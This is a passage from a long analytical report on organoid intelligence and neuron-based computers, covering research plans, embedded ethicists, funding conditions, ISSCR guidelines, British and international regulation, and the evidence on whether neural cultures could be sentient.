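Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues (2023) set out the research plan in *Organoid intelligence (OI)*. The organoids grown at Johns Hopkins were less than half a millimetre across and held fewer than 100,000 cells. The team wanted to grow organoids with about 10 million. At 12 weeks, the part of a human fetal brain that becomes the neocortex has about 3 billion cells, some 300 times as many as the planned organoid.

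Growing tissue that large requires a substitute for blood vessels, since nutrients soak in only about 0.3 millimetres. The team proposed tiny channels that supply food and oxygen and can also deliver chemical signals. Because a ball of tissue touches a flat chip only at the bottom, the team also proposed a soft shell of electrodes that folds around the organoid, like the cap doctors use to record brain waves. Later steps include connecting a brain organoid to a light-sensitive retinal organoid, then linking several organoids into a network that controls machines.

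Besides larger organoids, the researchers want tissue that is good at learning, which they define as showing and memorising a response to a pattern of stimulation more often. This requires memory, which the DishBrain cultures did not robustly keep from one session to the next. One method is to adjust growing conditions until 10–30% of an organoid's neurons switch on "immediate early genes" in response to an informative signal. Neurons switch these genes on rapidly when they process information, and the brain needs them to store memories. If 10–30% of the neurons respond, different groups could store different signals, but if nearly all of them responded at once, the activity would look more like a seizure.

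Smirnova and colleagues hope organoid intelligence will lead to medical benefits, particularly in dementia, and to computers that use less energy. They compare the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, with a supercomputer of roughly the same estimated speed that needs 21 megawatts. They concede that the comparison is only an illustration, because keeping a small organoid alive in a laboratory takes a lot of energy for very little tissue.

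Researchers in the organoid intelligence programme say they aim to recreate functions related to learning, cognition and computing, not human consciousness. But they also expect to face the Greely dilemma, named after the law professor Henry Greely. Researchers use organoids partly because experimenting on a living human brain would be wrong. But the more an organoid resembles a brain, the more useful it becomes and the harder it is to justify experimenting on it.

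### What the ethicists are supposed to do

Under the plan, an ethics team identifies, discusses and analyses problems as they arise during the research. Morales Pantoja and colleagues want every grant or every research team to include an ethicist or a scholar trained in neuroscience and society. The workshop's ethics group listed the questions they should address: whether an organoid could become conscious or feel pain, and at what stage of development; whether researchers must tell donors what they discover about the donors' health; and whether donors keep any say over uses that nobody mentioned when they signed the consent form.

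Smirnova and colleagues admit that embedded ethics has no built-in way to find out what the public wants, and that researchers can't leave this to ethicists. They therefore add a loop:

1. Researchers describe a specific application.
2. Ethicists analyse it using ethical theory.
3. Members of the public evaluate it, including people whom the work might especially affect, such as advocates for neurodiversity.
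4. The public's views go back to the researchers and ethicists, who take them into account in further work.

Nobody in this loop has the power to refuse an experiment. Neither the declaration nor the main text of the roadmap specifies a point at which work must stop. If an organoid acquired some of the features that matter morally, Smirnova and colleagues would want "deeper analysis and research" into the implications. Morales Pantoja and colleagues come closer to a limit in the workshop report, where they ask for "clear demarcations" between experiments that are allowed and those that researchers should not pursue. But the ethics group listed where those boundaries lie among its open questions.

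In 2022 it would have been hard to set a threshold based on learning, because Smirnova and colleagues knew of no published work that used brain organoids as learning systems and so had no results to base it on. The team could easily have set a provisional checkpoint based on size. Its target was 10 million cells, and it could have promised an outside review at one million, although that number would have been somewhat arbitrary. Size would also have been an imperfect guide, because after ten weeks in culture the organoids already had some myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, which a fetus starts to form only after 20 weeks.

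### What patients said, and what the public heard

The programme's organisers had some evidence on public attitudes from a pilot project based on interviews with 60 patients, which Debra Mathews of the Johns Hopkins Berman Institute of Bioethics presented at the workshop. Some of the patients had cystic fibrosis or a digestive, neurological or eye disease, and others were general outpatients. Most supported making and using organoids to improve health and find drugs. They were more guarded about brain organoids. They wanted to know the purpose of the research and thought it should have limits. The recommendations included asking donors for consent again as research changes, particularly if they were children when they gave the cells.

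The interviewees were unusually educated, with two-thirds holding a college degree and half of those also holding a graduate degree. The project also concentrated on organoids with realistic medical uses. Someone willing to donate cells for cystic fibrosis research might object to their use in a computer.

Later surveys by other groups support the concern about consent. Kataoka, Koike and Sawai (2025) surveyed 326 people for *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research* and found that many opposed broad consent. The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* describes broad consent as common practice in the field.

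The programme's choice of words may have made an informed public discussion harder. Nerlich (2024), in *Organoid Intelligence*, calls talk of intelligence in a dish, a phrase in the roadmap's full title, "a somewhat risky communicative move" because it invites science-fiction images. Hartung had also asked the workshop whether scientists could "grow the next supercomputer in a lab". Nerlich found only 27 newspaper items on organoid intelligence by October 2024, so few readers can have been misled, but one article included a picture of a computer replacing a brain.

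The workshop's ethics group had put consistent terminology first on its list. Yet *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* (Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova, 2024), a review of the ethics, reports that DishBrain's neurons can "exhibit sentience" without mentioning the special definition of the word. The review was submitted about seven months after the public dispute over that word. One might have expected an ethicist reading the draft to notice the omission.

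### An ethicist at every meeting

Hartung's laboratory practises a version of embedded ethics. Spichak reported in May 2026 that an ethicist attends all its meetings so that the group can discuss privacy or consciousness before a problem arises. In the same article, Hartung said that the experiments were still "so far away" from being "relevant material for ethicists".

If Hartung meant consciousness, he is probably right. He says in his 2024 review that organoids clearly lack the capacity for it now, and few scientists would disagree. An ethicist who joins before there is a serious problem can also learn the science and get to know the team, which is one of the main reasons for embedding one.

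The remark doesn't fit the programme's other ethical questions, though, because they don't depend on whether an organoid can feel. Donors are already giving cells, and the programme's own papers raise the questions of what donors should know and whether they keep any rights. Patents and royalties already exist too. If the head of a laboratory thinks of ethics mainly as a matter of future consciousness, the embedded ethicist may have trouble getting attention for anything else.

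The bioethicist Insoo Hyun describes a similar bias among ethicists. He told Harvard Magazine, in *A Bioethics View of Brain Organoids*, that philosophers who entered the field early were tempted to "zero in on the consciousness question" because their training had prepared them for stories about brains in vats. Regular contact with a laboratory should reduce this bias, because ethicists would see which decisions researchers face.

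It is hard to tell what difference the ethicist has made. Neither Spichak nor Hartung and colleagues, in their 2024 review, give an example of an experiment that the laboratory changed or dropped on ethical advice. The ethicist may have had no influence, or the team may have revised its plans on the ethicist's advice and published only the revised versions. A short log of the advice given and the team's response would allow outsiders to tell the difference.

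The collaboration has had some effect on scholarship. J. Lomax Boyd, a Berman Institute researcher who co-wrote the declaration and the roadmap, later published a framework for the moral status of organoids with Nethanel Lipshitz. In Hartung and colleagues' summary, Boyd and Lipshitz identify four features that matter: an evaluative stance, self-directedness, agency and other-directedness. They argue that consciousness matters morally if it makes these capacities possible. They want researchers to look for these capacities with behavioural studies like those used on animals, and warn against inferring morally relevant consciousness from anatomy alone.

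This gives a laboratory something more specific to look for than "consciousness". But an organoid can't show behaviour until someone connects it to a task, so a team following this advice would have to build the connected system, which is more worrying, before it could assess it.

### Ethics as a condition of funding

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, required its grantees to adopt something close to embedded ethics. NSF planned to spend US$30 million over two years through its call for organoid intelligence proposals, *Emerging Frontiers in Research and Innovation (EFRI-2024/25)*, with up to US$2 million for each four-year project.

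Every team had to cover three research "threads": the theory of biological computing, the tissue and hardware, and the ethical, legal and social implications. Scholars working on the third thread had to help shape the research throughout the project. Each team also had to include social science expertise in its leadership, justify its approach ethically, explain its choice of cell lines, and propose measurable goals for both the ethics work and the engineering. Reviewers considered the ethics when they scored the proposal.

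NSF's approach is stronger than the Johns Hopkins plan in one important respect, since a team that ignored ethics could lose its funding. NSF would also return without review any proposal that used human embryonic stem cells or combined human and animal tissue into a chimera. It set no comparable limit on how large a human iPSC organoid could grow, what it could learn or how a team could stimulate it.

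The agency announced the first seven awards, worth US$14 million in total, in 2024.

| University | Living material | Aim | Does NSF's summary mention ethics research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Human brain organoids | Adaptive computing inspired by the brain | Yes |
| Harvard | Neural tissue with soft electronics | Long-running, complex computation | Yes |
| Maryland | Neuronal organoids | Learning patterns in space and time | No |
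| California, Irvine | Three-dimensional neural networks | Interpreting brain signals that control movement | No |
| Notre Dame | Heart muscle cells | Dense, energy-efficient memory | No |
| Virginia Tech | Balls of cells on fibres | Computing with tissue that can physically change | No |
| MIT | Liver organoids with engineered gene circuits | Learning to respond to toxins and infections | No |

The last column is weak evidence, because NSF describes each project in only a sentence or so and the call required all of them to study ethics. The second column is more interesting because it shows that at least two of the seven projects don't use neural tissue. NSF's use of "organoid intelligence" therefore includes liver tissue that adapts to poison, and an ethicist on that project would have little reason to spend time on whether the tissue can feel pain.

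Funding continued after the first round. In October 2025 Boise State's *Researchers awarded $2 million grant to advance organoid intelligence research* announced a four-year project led by three engineers and Don Winiecki, a professor of educational leadership, research and technology. A team could meet the funding call's request for expertise in social science and in the implications of the research without hiring a professional bioethicist.

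It is too early to judge the funded teams by their results. They must report to NSF every year, but the call requires only one report written for the public, due within 120 days after a grant ends. For four-year awards made in 2024, that means 2028 or early 2029. Teams can publish sooner, and a paper describing a change made on ethical advice would be more useful than another general framework.

### What academic groups have taught organoids

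The best-known academic result is Brainoware, a system that Cai and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces*, a review of the field, calls it a milestone. Cai and colleagues stimulated a brain organoid electrically and used its responses for speech recognition, through a method called reservoir computing. In the simplest version,

y = W · r(x)

Here *x* is the input, such as a sound converted into pulses, and r(x) is the tissue's response at the electrodes. A computer multiplies that response by a set of weights, W, to produce the answer *y*. Training changes only the weights. The tissue works as a "reservoir" that turns the input into a richer signal, which simple software can sort.

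An organoid can be useful for reservoir computing without learning anything, as in the Bristol group's Braille experiment. The NSF-funded projects at Michigan and Virginia Tech also use reservoir computing.

Alysson Muotri's laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, has connected brain organoids to robots. According to Hartung and colleagues, an organoid's electrical activity controlled the movements of a spider-shaped robot. When the robot came close to a wall, its sensors triggered pulses back to the organoid. This closed loop could in principle have let the tissue learn from the consequences of its activity. However, Hartung and colleagues describe the work as largely unpublished, so outsiders can't easily check whether the organoid improved or who approved the experiment.

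These results support Hartung's view that the technology is at an early stage. He told Spichak that a biocomputer that learns might need several years of training, as people do, which would limit its uses. In the 2023 roadmap, he and his colleagues had expected faster decisions and continuous learning. Slow progress makes light oversight easier to defend but leaves more time to agree on a stopping point.

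### Advice without a veto

Embedded ethicists can raise concerns earlier than outside critics. DishBrain's critics raised their questions after the experiments, when the team could only reply. An ethicist at a weekly meeting can ask about donor consent before the laboratory orders the cells, and ask again when the project changes. A committee usually sees a written proposal, which may be out of date within months. Hartung and colleagues also argue that ordinary research ethics committees lack the expertise to evaluate every aspect of a new organoid experiment.

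The method depends heavily on the team. A scientist who wants advice will get more from an embedded ethicist than from a form, but one who doesn't can ignore the advice. The ethicist may also come to share the team's interests. Boyd and Jeffrey Kahn, who directs the Berman Institute, co-wrote the roadmap, which promotes the field as well as planning it. It is harder, even for an honest ethicist, to recommend stopping a project after helping to launch it, especially if the project pays part of their salary.

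Defenders can answer that outsiders also get a hearing. Hartung spoke about organoid intelligence at a conference in April 2025, on a panel with ethicists from Italy, Greece and Japan, according to the International Neuroethics Society's *Organoid Intelligence* (2025). The schedule allowed ten minutes for each speaker and 15 for discussion, which is enough time to exchange views but not to review anyone's experiments. Defenders could also say that if embedded ethicists had a veto, researchers might stop mentioning half-formed ideas to them. That is a good reason to give the power to stop work to somebody else, but not to withhold it from everyone.

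There is little evidence that embedding ethicists works. Smirnova and colleagues call it a standard approach in interdisciplinary ethics research, and Nerlich places it in the well-established tradition of responsible innovation, which tries to consider a technology's social effects while scientists are still developing it. But being standard does not show that a method is effective, and neither source compares teams with and without an ethicist. A useful test would follow similar projects in both kinds of team and count the changes to consent forms, experimental limits and decisions to stop.

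Stanford's Brain Organogenesis Program is a rough comparison from within organoid research. Since 2018 it has brought the neuroscientist Sergiu Pașca together with Greely and others to keep ethics at the core of the work, according to Stanford Medicine's *Considering assembloids and organoids*. After years of working together in this way, Pașca and Greely evidently did not think it was enough for the whole field. They co-wrote the 2025 call for a continuing international process because specific guidelines had struggled to keep up with the science, according to Stanford's *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research*.

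The public may agree with them. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* reports that, in the limited public engagement so far, people broadly supported organoid research but preferred public-sector control and ethical oversight to peer review and self-regulation. Even with a conscientious ethicist, embedded ethics without outside review is closer to self-regulation.

Hartung and colleagues don't claim that it is sufficient either. Their 2024 review suggests extending the kind of oversight used for human embryo research to organoid studies that approach a threshold of moral concern. They don't define the threshold, but an embedded ethicist would be well placed to notice a project approaching it. The laboratory could give the ethicist the right to refer an experiment to an outside committee and have the team wait for its answer. The ethicist would still have no veto,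 and researchers could keep speaking freely about everything else.

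## Guidelines and law on neural organoids

Hartung's suggestion of embryo-style oversight for some organoid experiments would be a real change from the current rules. The main international guidelines for stem cell work, published by the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), require no specialised review for growing a neural organoid. National laws mostly deal with where the cells came from. Several expert groups have examined this arrangement since 2021, and none of those described here has called for a new law on organoids right away.

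### How ISSCR classifies an organoid

ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025) sorts projects by the amount of review they need.

| Category | What researchers must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Nothing beyond ordinary laboratory review | Making iPSCs, turning stem cells into neurons, growing organoids |
| 1B | Report the work to a specialised review body | Adding human stem cells to an animal embryo in a dish |
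| 2 | Get the specialised body's approval first | Growing a human embryo for up to 14 days |
| 3A | Wait, because the work is unsafe or ethically unresolved | Starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo |
| 3B | Not do it at all | Putting a human embryo into an animal's womb |

A specialised review has to include scientists, ethicists, someone who knows the local rules, and members of the public whom the institution doesn't employ. Work in category 1A is exempt from this review, although the usual laboratory committees should still confirm that it belongs there. Wu Tsai Neuro's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), an account of an expert conference that a Stanford institute sponsored, wrongly describes organoid work in a dish as reportable, which would put it in category 1B.

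Organoids like FinalSpark's belong in 1A. Flat cultures like those in DishBrain and the CL1 probably do too, because 1A covers "routine research practices" such as turning stem cells into particular cell types. A strict committee might object that teaching neurons to play Pong isn't routine, and the ISSCR's laboratory guidelines don't settle that point. They don't mention computing, so connecting an organoid to a game or selling access to it doesn't move it into a stricter category.

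ISSCR exempts neural organoids because it sees no biological evidence of consciousness or pain in them. It tells researchers to be aware of ethical issues that might arise as organoids mature for longer or as laboratories join several together, but it doesn't specify when an organoid would stop being exempt. ISSCR (2025) released the current edition, version 1.2, in August 2025 but changed only the parts on embryo models. The text on organoids still dates from 2021, the year before the DishBrain paper.

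Embryo models are structures grown from stem cells that imitate an early embryo, and ISSCR treats them very differently from neural organoids. According to BioNews' *ISSCR requires expanded oversight of embryo models, bans ectogenesis*, the 2025 update to its guidelines widened oversight of these models and prohibited using them to grow an embryo outside the womb. Every organised three-dimensional model now needs approval from a specialised committee, which should review more complex models more closely. Researchers have to explain why a simpler model won't do. ISSCR rules out open-ended approval, and researchers have to propose a time limit tied to stages of development. They report to the committee as the work proceeds and can ask for more time only if they have kept it up to date.

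That is staged review, though it isn't called that, and it applies to embryo models without proof that they feel anything. The same questions would suit neural tissue. For instance, a committee could ask Cortical Labs why its next culture needs more cell types than the last and when the company will report the results.

ISSCR calls its guidelines a code of conduct for all researchers in the field, which presumably includes those at companies. The guidelines do not supersede local law, according to ISSCR's *Fundamental Ethical Principles*, and ISSCR relies on self-regulation to enforce them. Funders can make compliance a condition of grants, and journal editors can ask authors to confirm it. A company that is funded by sales and investors and doesn't need to publish can ignore the guidelines with few consequences. Cortical Labs and FinalSpark do publish, but exempt work needs no specialised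 approval that an editor could ask about.

### One British cell, from donor to computer

Suppose a woman in England gives a blood sample for research, and years later a company sells a computer containing neurons made from it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics sets out the law that would apply from donation to sale.

The sample itself has good protection. The Human Tissue Act 2004 applies to "relevant material", which means anything that includes human cells, apart from eggs and sperm. The woman must consent to its storage and use for research, and nobody can presume her consent. The Human Tissue Authority licenses the establishments that store such samples. (Scotland has a separate system with comparable standards.)

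Then a laboratory reprogrammes some of her blood cells into an iPSC line. The Act's exclusion for laboratory-made material now applies, so the authority's power ends. If the woman withdraws her consent after this point, it may be impossible in practice to act on it. A material transfer agreement can pass on limits from her original consent, as ISSCR recommends, but those limits then depend on what the contract says and whether the parties enforce it.

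The project would have received more scrutiny if the cells had come from a donated embryo. Even then, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority's remit ends once scientists have taken the embryo apart and made a cell line. However, its research licences require them to deposit the line in the UK Stem Cell Bank, whose steering committee approves the projects that receive lines. The bank isn't a statutory regulator, and following its code is voluntary. Nobody has to deposit an iPSC line there, and the committee has no say over its use. The use of one organoid could therefore be reviewed while the use of a similar one on a neighbouring chip is not, purely because of where the cells came from.

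Next, the company grows neurons from the woman's cell line and puts them on a chip. No British regulator covers this step. To put the same tissue into a rat, the company would need separate licences for the premises, the researcher and the project, after review by an animal welfare and ethics body. Connecting the tissue to a computer requires none of these. General rules on laboratory and product safety would still apply, but they don't address what the neurons might experience.

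The medicines regulator has no reason to examine a neuron-based computer, and the patent office may be the only public body with a reason to consider the morality of the finished machine. British law allows patents on inventions that use iPSCs, but not on inventions whose commercial use would be contrary to public policy or morality. If an examiner refused a patent on that ground, the company could still sell the computer, but would find it harder to stop others from copying it.

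### Why the Nuffield Council advised against a new law

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics published its report on 12 May 2026. Emily Jackson, a law professor at the London School of Economics, chaired the working group, which met seven times between August 2025 and February 2026. The group concluded that a new Act of Parliament would be premature and out of proportion to the present problems. It considered organoids and similar systems to be models of brain tissue, not brains, and thought they lacked the complexity that might suggest sentience. It knew of no other evidence that they need legal protection.

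Jackson's group also worried about how slowly Parliament works. A law about one technology can be out of date soon after it passes, and may leave out the next technology that raises the same problem. The group would prefer the government to prepare a general approach, with criteria for quickly regulating new biotechnologies when evidence appears. The concern has some merit, since a law on "organoids" passed in 2021 would probably have missed both DishBrain and the CL1, which use flat cultures.

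In the meantime, the council wants regulators, funders, tissue banks, journal editors and neuroscientists to write best-practice guidance together. The guidance would cover companies as well as universities and describe features of an experiment that call for closer ethical scrutiny, without implying that the work must stop. The council also wants funders to pay for research into what the British public thinks of neural organoids, which nobody has yet studied. It asks the Home Office to update its 2016 guidance on putting human material into animals, which builds on a 2011 report that predates the first neural organoids.

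The council recommends that tissue banks refuse requests from abroad if the planned use would break British law or fall short of accepted British ethical standards. It had poorly protected laboratory animals in mind, and the rule could work well for them. The rule would do little about biocomputing, because British law doesn't forbid it and nobody in Britain has yet agreed any standards for it.

Record-keeping is the weakest part of the plan. Britain has no systematic way to monitor organoid research, and scientists don't have to register basic research even with their own institutions. The council wants every institution, including commercial ones, to log its projects, and wants biobanks, funders and regulators to discuss collecting the data centrally. The council needs this data to judge when a law is necessary, but it admits that it isn't obvious who would run a national register, and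 that nobody could make people contribute to it without a change in the law. Companies with something awkward to report would be the most likely not to contribute.

A short Act that required only registration would avoid this problem. It would still have to define what must be registered, and a voluntary scheme could start sooner. But registration would not restrict experiments, so the argument that organoids are too simple to need protection is not a reason to oppose it.

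The council wants the question of legislation kept under regular review and suggests that the Human Tissue Authority contribute through its normal monitoring of new science. The council doesn't set a date for the next review or give anyone sole responsibility for it.

Public bodies and scientists responded warmly. The Health Research Authority (2026) welcomed the call for guidance on the day the report was published, and said that organoid research falls within its remit if it involves people or their tissue. It is far from clear whether neurons from an old cell line count as somebody's tissue for this purpose, so the statement does little to close the gap. The British Neuroscience Association (2026) brought a position statement to a meeting about the guidance that the council convened that summer. Danielle Hamm, the director of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, used the report to argue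 that Britain should regulate new biotechnologies before problems arise instead of reacting to them. This is an unusual argument to attach to a report that advises against legislating yet, but the two are consistent if the government does the preparatory work.

### From the National Academies to Asilomar

American experts had reached a similar conclusion five years earlier. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, covered the field's science, ethics and oversight in *The Emerging Field of Human Neural Organoids, Transplants, and Chimeras* (2021). According to Amanda Heidt's *New Report Dissects Ethics of Emerging Human Brain Cell Models*, its message was that current oversight was sufficient. The National Academies also said that both laws and voluntary guidelines face a difficulty because people hold strong and often inconsistent views on this research, some religious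 and some not.

The National Academies write such reports only when someone pays for them, so nobody had the job of checking whether oversight was still sufficient once companies began selling neurons on chips. Pașca, Arlotta and colleagues (2025), in *The need for a global effort to attend to human neural organoid*, called for a continuing international process to fill that role. The 17 authors had met in 2024 to write their own recommendations but, according to The Scientist's *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation*, came to doubt that a group of neuroscientists and bioethicists had the knowledge or the legitimacy to do it.

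In November 2025, Sergiu Pașca and Henry Greely brought together more than 70 people, including patient advocates and journalists, at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the safety of genetic engineering in 1975. According to Wu Tsai Neuro, participants thought that existing oversight was too slow and gave too narrow a view of the field. ISSCR had substantially revised its guidelines three times in 18 years. University committees review one project at a time and can't tell what hundreds of laboratories are doing collectively. Some participants also recalled that during the debate over editing human embryos, several organisations wrote guidance, but most of them then moved on to other subjects.

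The participants mostly preferred guidance to binding rules, and some wanted any new body to stay advisory. According to Stanford, they also tended to oppose firm prohibitions for now because these might delay treatments. Patient advocates at the meeting said they didn't want the research to slow down. Their argument is weaker for biocomputing, and some people at the meeting doubted that biocomputing met any real need.

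On sentience, participants thought current organoids were unlikely to have morally relevant capacities. These organoids lack the connections between the thalamus and the cortex that many scientists consider essential for consciousness in mammals. Unless transplanted, they also cannot sense or act on the world. This second reason applies better to an organoid in a shaker than to a culture in a closed loop such as DishBrain, which acted on a simulated world.

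The largest organoids now have one to two million neurons, about as many as a honeybee, and scientists increasingly regard bees as possibly sentient. Some participants at the meeting proposed defining combinations of size, complexity and function that would trigger mandatory ethical review. Wu Tsai Neuro's report leaves the theory behind such thresholds to a parallel academic discussion and recommends that the people writing guidelines generally not wait for it.

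The first draft of the guidelines is supposed to cover animals that receive transplants, donors' consent to new uses, misuse such as weapons research, communication, and treatments for patients. The list doesn't include whether an organoid in a dish could suffer, which is the question people ask most often about biocomputing. Starting with the other topics is defensible, since a rat with a human transplant can certainly suffer and an organoid probably can't.

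Companies also have less reason than universities to take part, because the suggested incentives were ethics requirements from journals, conditions on grants, and rules for members of professional societies. The report recommends bringing in more people from industry, some of whom are already helping to write recommendations elsewhere. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs co-wrote *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* (Ishida, Kagan and colleagues, 2026), which presents the recommendations of an Asia Pacific group of ethicists and scientists. He knows the technology better than most regulators do, and also has a commercial interest in what they decide.

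### The United States, Germany and China

The Nuffield Council also compared Britain with three other countries, as things stood in early 2026.

In the United States, the rules depend on who funds the research. Federal money can't support research that creates or destroys embryos, and can support work on embryonic stem cells only if the cell line is on an approved register. Organoids made from iPSCs are largely unregulated at the federal level. Researchers with federal grants still face review by their universities' committees, while those with private money may be able to do work that federal funders wouldn't support. In The Transmitter's *What is the future of organoid and assembloid regulation*, Kate MacDuffie of the University of Washington describes each stem cell committee as "a bit of an island", with policies that vary between universities and states. The committees have no shared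 guidance on how to turn ISSCR's categories into questions for researchers.

Germany is much stricter about embryos. Scientists there may use only imported embryonic stem cell lines that date from before May 2007, and a federal institute decides on each project with advice from an ethics commission. None of this applies to iPSCs, so a German biocomputing company could avoid the strictest stem cell law of the three countries by starting with skin cells, as it probably would anyway. In 2023 the Leopoldina, the German national academy of sciences, judged that existing rules were adequate for organoids in a dish. It recommended monitoring the field, and specialised review for transplants into animal brains.

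China has gone furthest in writing rules specific to organoids. In April 2025 a national ethics committee issued guidelines on human organoid research, the first organoid-specific guidelines anywhere that the Nuffield Council knew of. The guidelines call for expert review committees and for asking donors for consent again when research changes direction unexpectedly. They also call for researchers to monitor neural organoids for signs of emerging consciousness by recording electrical activity and checking it against other biological markers.

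Biocomputing laboratories could easily do the recording, since their machines already save the neurons' spikes. Interpreting the recordings would be harder. According to a commentary, which the council relied on because the original guidelines are in Chinese, the guidelines contain no numerical thresholds. A laboratory could therefore follow the monitoring rule and still not know which readings should cause concern.

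### Too early, for how long?

The experts who advised restraint in legislating had good grounds. Nobody has shown that a neural organoid or a flat culture of neurons feels anything, and Parliament would struggle to set a sensible threshold while scientists disagree about what to measure. A clumsy law might also delay research on diseases that have few treatments. American, German and British bodies examined the question separately and reached much the same view, which makes it harder to attribute that view to the bias of a single committee.

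In date order, though, their advice looks more like repeated postponement. The National Academies found oversight sufficient in 2021, and ISSCR exempted organoids the same year. In 2024 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics said that whether and how to regulate needed further work. ISSCR reopened its guidelines in 2025 but did not change the organoid passage. In 2026 the Nuffield Council called legislation premature, and the Asilomar report proposed two to three years of work to produce, among other things, a first draft of guidelines. Over the same period, Cortical Labs moved from DishBrain to racks of CL1s.

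On sentience, regulatory restraint still seems right because the systems on sale are very simple. However, nobody has said clearly what would end it. The Nuffield Council accepts that current law would be insufficient if models began to show evidence of emerging sentience, but experts haven't agreed on what that evidence would be. Until they do, a regulator could keep deciding that it is too early to act.

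Other parts of the gap don't depend on sentience. A register of projects would be useful even if no culture on it felt anything, and so would a requirement that companies show their plans to someone outside the company. Neither seems to need more evidence before work on it starts. If funders back the Asilomar plan and work begins soon, a first draft of the international guidelines should be ready in late 2028 or 2029. DayOne and its partners may have decided by then whether to install their thousand units.

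## Comparing the cases and testing proposed triggers for review

Until new guidelines arrive, review of neuron-based computers depends on existing checks. The table summarizes what public records show about those checks in the four main cases. "Documented" means the records show a check or a limit, "absent" means they show there was none, and "unknown" means they don't show either way.

| Place | DishBrain | CL1 | Neuroplatform | Johns Hopkins programme |
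|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Documented: a committee approved the mouse work | Not needed for human neurons | Not needed for human neurons | Not needed for human organoids in a dish |
| Donors | Unknown: no details of the parents' consent | Partly documented: the chief executive gave cells for the Doom neurons | Unknown: the donors are anonymous | Unknown, though ethicists have asked patients what they would want |
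| Tissue | Documented: supply contracts, with unpublished terms | Documented for biosafety, unknown for tissue law | Absent: FinalSpark says established cell lines need no approval | Unknown |
| Funder | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; the NSF awards that required ethics research went elsewhere |
| Institution | Unknown for the human cells | Unknown in Melbourne and Singapore | Absent at FinalSpark, unknown at customers' universities | Documented: an ethicist attends laboratory meetings; committee review unknown |
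| Product | No product | Documented: a licence allows only research and education | Documented: free accounts were for research only | No computer on sale |
| User | The team ran the game itself | Absent: buyers need not show ethics approval | Absent: users need not disclose their purpose | The team uses its own organoids |

Most of the documented checks concern where the cells came from or how people handle them. There is no record that anyone needed outside approval for what they did with the neurons once they were on a chip. The Johns Hopkins programme pays more attention to how researchers use the tissue, but its ethicist only advises.

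Less is also documented once the systems move from the laboratory to the market, because customers bring their own experiments. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that Neuroplatform users don't have to say how they intend to use the organoids. Some of the cases marked "unknown" probably had approvals that nobody published. But even a full committee hearing might not have covered the cultures themselves. Koplin and Savulescu (2020) point out in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* that Australia's National Statement protects tissue donors but doesn't consider an organoid's well-being.

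### Could any of these systems feel anything?

The gaps in donor consent matter whether or not a culture can feel, because donors have interests of their own. The lack of review for experiments matters more if the tissue might suffer.

Scientists disagree about what sentience requires, but Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, argues that they could still agree on which positions to take seriously. The strictest of these is that only primates have the necessary brain mechanisms. Others require the neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, or something that does the same job in another animal. The most generous is that the midbrain, the top of the brainstem, is enough, as is a structure with a similar function in an insect. Birch thinks the evidence doesn't support acting on views outside this range, such as the view that a spinal cord can feel by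 itself.

A full CL1 holds nearly as many neurons as a bee, which Birch counts as a sentience candidate. The small size of the cultures is therefore not enough to dismiss the worry, though people often dismiss it for that reason. High neuron counts can also mislead. The human cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex, yet people born without a cerebellum can develop otherwise normal cognition.

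The missing brain regions are a better reason for doubt. DishBrain was a flat layer of cortical cells, and the Neuroplatform's organoids resemble only the forebrain. In *Brain organoids, consciousness, ethics and moral status*, Jeziorski, Brandt and colleagues (2023) distinguish the brain activity that produces an experience from the conditions that make experience possible. On their account, that activity occurs mostly in the cortex. The thalamus controls which signals reach the cortex, and the brainstem regulates sleep and wakefulness. Birch compares the brainstem's role in this kind of theory to that of a computer's power cable.

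Organoids reverse the usual positions in the debate about animal sentience. Scientists who think the midbrain produces feeling usually take animal sentience very seriously, but they have little reason to expect sentience in cortical tissue alone. Those who favour the cortex have more reason to worry about organoids, though most of them also think a human cortex needs a brainstem to activate it.

DishBrain's lack of a midbrain also weakens one argument for caution about it. Milford and colleagues relied on Mark Solms's account of feeling, which Birch classes as a theory centred on the midbrain. The argument would be stronger for a later system with midbrain tissue, or with something that did the same job.

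The cultures have no bodies. Neuroscientists have experimented on small samples of cortex for years without anyone suggesting that the samples might feel anything, and Birch thinks tissue outside an animal deserves the same scepticism unless evidence suggests otherwise. The brain has no pain receptors, but Koplin and Savulescu suggest that a conscious organoid could still suffer from sensory deprivation.

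### Brain waves and critical states

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Alysson Muotri's laboratory in San Diego. In 2019 Trujillo and colleagues reported recording from cortical organoids every week for ten months. The organoids alternated between long quiet periods and short bursts in which many neurons fired together, and the bursts became stronger and more frequent. Jeziorski and colleagues, who include Muotri, write that nobody had previously recorded such brain-like waves from a laboratory-made system.

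The team then trained a statistical model to estimate the age of premature babies from features of their brain recordings. The model also estimated the age of organoids older than 25 weeks more accurately than chance. Birch calls this result a "wake-up call", but cautions that the model detected similarities, so it could succeed despite large differences. The organoids were also vastly smaller than a baby's brain and had no brainstem or blood supply. An organoid placed on the Neuroplatform at 12 weeks that survived there for 100 days would only just reach the age at which the comparison worked.

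The near-critical state that DishBrain's cultures reached during play is weaker evidence. Brett Kagan has denied that criticality is a marker of consciousness, and the experiment gives no reason to doubt him. The cultures approached criticality when they received structured information about the game, so the state may reflect only the input. The recordings also can't show whether criticality distinguishes conscious systems from unconscious ones, which a useful marker would have to do.

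### Four theories and one exception

Montoya and Montoya (2023), in *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?*, applied four theories of consciousness to DishBrain.

- On global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when many specialised brain systems can use it. DishBrain had something like attention and movement, but no long-term memory and no system for assigning value.
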